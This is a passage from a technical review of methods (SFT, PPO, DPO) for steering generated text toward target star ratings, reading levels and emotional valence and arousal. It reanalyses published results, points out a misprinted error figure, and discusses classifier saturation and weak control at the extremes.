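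These experiments are weak evidence about graded targets because none of them used moderately positive text as the target, and a two-class classifier gives mild and strong praise almost the same probability. DPO's advantage might carry over if the preferred text in each pair were the one closer to the target, but none of these studies compared that setup with PPO.

### Star ratings and reading levels in one pipeline

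Gu and colleagues used the same model and training sequence for both the five star ratings and the four reading levels. The table gives their results. "Miss" is the distance between a level's average score and its target, averaged over the levels. "Overlap" is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the source and the rewrite share in the same order.

| Method | Miss, FRE points | Overlap, readability | Miss, stars | Overlap, stars |
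|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | 15.44 | 59.3 | 0.306 | 47.6 |
| SFT | 8.81 | 60.5 | 0.223 | 45.2 |
| PPO, level and meaning rewards | 6.39 | 59.0 | 0.219 | 48.2 |
| PPO, vocabulary and meaning rewards | 5.55 | 57.0 | 0.220 | 48.0 |
| PPO, all three rewards | 5.86 | 58.3 | 0.219 as printed | 47.8 |

On readability, PPO reduced how far outputs missed the target by 27% to 37%. It also separated the levels better, whereas in the news-summary and Newsela experiments it made everything easier to read. With all three rewards, the average FRE rose from 74.0 to 78.9 for elementary school and fell from 32.3 to 26.7 for college, while the two middle levels moved by a point or less. No version's elementary-school average reached 80, the lower edge of that band.

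PPO reduced the error in star ratings by about 2% at most. Overlap with the source changed most clearly, rising by about three points. Keeping more of the original wording seems to have been easier for PPO than changing the rating, though this is hard to confirm without a run that leaves out the meaning reward.

The comparison with GPT-4o-mini exaggerates the benefit of training. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write the SFT data, their prompt gave the target FRE and described the vocabulary and sentence structure for each level, but the baseline prompt only named the level. Part of the reported 64% improvement over the baseline could therefore have come from better instructions.

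The main metric averages the same level and vocabulary rewards used in training, so it is circular, and nobody rated the outputs. On star ratings, this metric rose only from 0.43 to 0.45. PPO barely raised these rewards, so the weak result is not a case of rewards rising without the text improving.

### A misprint and what the averages hide

Gu and colleagues report one of the star-rating errors incorrectly. With all three rewards and a five-star target, the average rating was 4.9374, which is 0.0626 below 5, but they list the error as 0.0374. Their row for the level and meaning rewards has the same average rating and correctly lists the error as 0.0626.

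A count elsewhere in the paper also rules out 0.0374. The judge gave five stars to 4,743 of the 5,000 texts written for that target. The other 257 must each have missed by at least one star, so the average miss can't be below 0.051. Correcting the figure raises the overall miss from 0.219 to 0.224, so the policy that the paper calls best for sentiment was only level with SFT in average star rating.

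Errors in opposite directions also cancel in these averages. For the four-star target, the average rating was 4.146, only 0.146 too high. But the judge gave five stars to 1,916 of the 5,000 texts, each one star too high. For the average to be 4.146, the texts rated below four must have been too low by a total of 1,185 stars. The average error per text was therefore (1,916 + 1,185) ÷ 5,000, or 0.62 stars, more than four times the error in the published average.

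Based on the same numbers, the judge placed between 38% and 54% of the texts at the intended four stars. The share is 38% if every low text missed by one star and 54% if every one missed by three. The true figure is probably near the lower end, since most of the judge's confusions were between neighbouring ratings.

For the three-star target, GPT-4o-mini's average rating was 2.95, the closest of any method, while SFT averaged 3.39. But GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.23 on the reward-based metric, against 0.37 for SFT. Many of GPT-4o-mini's texts were probably too positive or too negative, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

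### Why the classifier reward added so little

SFT may simply have left little to improve in the average ratings. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, measure how strongly a model responds to a request with what they call gain, the slope of the achieved level against the requested one:

gain = Σ (t − mean of t) × (s − mean of s) ÷ Σ (t − mean of t)²

Here t is the requested level and s is the judge's score. A gain of 1 means that the score rises as fast as the request, and a gain of 0 means that the model ignores it. Applying the formula to the published averages for each level gives these figures:

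| Method | Gain, readability | Gain, star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| SFT | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| PPO, level and meaning rewards | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| PPO, vocabulary and meaning rewards | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| PPO, all three rewards | 0.75 | 0.93 |

After SFT, the star ratings already followed the request almost one for one, while the reading levels were still too close together. This difference can't fully explain the result, because individual four-star texts still missed their target by 0.62 stars on average, and PPO could still have made them much more consistent.

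The filter on the SFT data probably mattered too. A classifier had already checked the rating of every synthetic review that Gu and colleagues used, and a DistilBERT classifier then supplied the PPO reward and the test score. SFT had therefore already taught the policy much of what this kind of classifier scores highly. The readability filter was looser than the readability reward. An elementary-school text with an FRE of 81 falls inside the band, but the PPO reward peaked at 90, so PPO could still move the policy's outputs toward the middle of the band.

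The middle star ratings may also be hard to tell apart, even in real reviews. The paper lists "overall" as a typical word for both three and four stars. The prompt for the synthetic data may have made this worse by calling for wording that strongly reflected the target rating and banning vague terms such as "okay" and "fine", which are natural in a three-star review. The paper gives no scores for the judge on human-written four-star reviews, so it is unclear how far below 0.62 a perfect policy could get.

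Saturated probabilities are another possible cause. At five stars, 95% of the texts already had the right rating, so most may have received nearly the full reward. At four stars, roughly half the texts or more had the wrong rating, so the rewards must have varied and given PPO some signal, though an overconfident classifier would have weakened it. Class probability also ignores the order of the ratings, but that matters less when most errors are one star away.

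The filtered data and the easily confused middle ratings seem the most likely causes, because they explain both the strong SFT averages and the remaining errors in individual texts. Two easy checks would help. Running the judge on real reviews would show how much of the 0.62 comes from the judge, and a histogram of its probabilities on the SFT model's texts would show whether they saturate. If many are near 0 or 1, a reward with partial credit for neighbouring ratings is worth trying.

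### Continuous scales of emotion

*VA-DPO* (Kim, 2026) used DPO with a distance reward and found a much larger gain over SFT. Each target had two parts, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or excited it is), both on a scale from −1 to 1. A target could therefore represent an emotion such as "mildly downcast but calm".

The judge was a regressor trained on EmoBank, a collection of about 10,000 English sentences with human ratings. For each prompt and target, Llama 3.1 8B generated several responses, and the judge measured how far each was from the target. DPO then trained on pairs in which one response was closer to the target than the other by more than a set margin. The table gives the average distance from the target, as measured by the judge and by a held-out regressor.

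| Method | Distance, training judge | Distance, held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.138 | 0.163 |
| Prompt with four examples | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| SFT | 0.131 | 0.150 |
| DPO with four emotion categories | 0.107 | 0.120 |
| DPO with distances, no margin | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| DPO with distances and a margin of 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

Distance-based rewards worked better than category-based rewards, but the categories recorded only whether valence and arousal were positive or negative. A five-level classifier would have been a stronger baseline. The held-out judge produced the same ranking, but it was also trained on EmoBank and could share errors from its ratings.

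SFT did worse than a prompt with four examples. It was trained on EmoBank's own sentences, while the SFT data for the star ratings were rewrites already filtered by a classifier. This difference is only suggestive evidence that filtering had already achieved much of the possible gain in the star-rating experiment, because the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and algorithms.

The trained model gave better control, but its responses were less relevant and less fluent than the prompted model's. A language model rated the responses from 1 to 5 without being told which method produced them. Relevance was 3.11 for the trained model and 3.68 for the prompted model, and fluency was 4.08 and 4.36. Kim suggests that steering a response towards an emotion can take it slightly off topic.

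The small distances also hide a failure at the extremes, because the test used EmoBank ratings as targets and most of them are close to neutral. Kim and Khalid varied the requested valence from −1 to 1 and found that a model trained on such targets had a gain of only 0.26. When they requested 1, it reached about 0.19. The correlation between requested and achieved valence was still 0.94, because the responses changed in the right direction, though by far too little.

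They trace this to the responses available for training. The most extreme valence among the candidates for each prompt averaged only 0.22 in absolute value, so the preferred responses in DPO training were rarely strongly emotional. When they drew targets evenly from the whole scale, sampled at a higher temperature and used 16 candidates per prompt, the gain rose to 0.40. Qwen3-8B reached 0.44 with the same method. They made the three changes together, so it is unclear how much each one helped, though drawing targets evenly raised the gain to 0.33 on its own.

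Arousal was harder to control. Its gain was 0.13 before the changes and averaged 0.14 after them, with large differences between training runs.

Part of the apparent weakness probably comes from the regressor. Like other judges trained on squared error, it tends to score extreme texts too moderately, even when they are perfectly written. Its concordance coefficient, which measures agreement with human ratings, was 0.79 for valence and 0.55 for arousal. If its predictions are calibrated, dividing the coefficient c by 2 − c gives the gain it would measure for perfect texts, which is about 0.65 for valence and 0.38 for arousal. The model still fell well short of these values, but by less than the comparison with 1 suggests. Kim and Khalid got a similar result from a second regressor, but it was trained on the same corpus and would have much the same bias, so their result doesn't show how much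 of the weakness comes from the regressor. They did not ask people whether the responses expressed the requested intensity.

The star-rating results fit their explanation, since the SFT data there included 4,000 approved rewrites for every rating and the gain was 0.93. PPO might also have less trouble with extremes than DPO does with a fixed set of candidates, though neither study tested this. PPO samples new texts from the current policy, so each improvement can make slightly stronger texts available for the next update.

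A better judge would help with either method. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) reports that classifiers built on BERT-like models fail to capture emotional intensity, and that generative models fine-tuned on human scores from 0 to 100 do substantially better. The labels may matter as much as the type of model, because most emotion classifiers are trained only to identify which emotion is present. The valence regressor was also a BERT-like model, but it was trained on graded ratings, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of humans.

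Some applications may not need training. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to valence and arousal. Shifting the activity along these directions while the model writes makes the text steadily more or less pleasant or excited. The same shifts also changed how often the models refused requests or flattered users, which could be unwelcome in a system meant only to adjust tone. Kim notes that it is hard to match the size of a shift to an exact target, and has planned but not yet run a comparison with this kind of steering.
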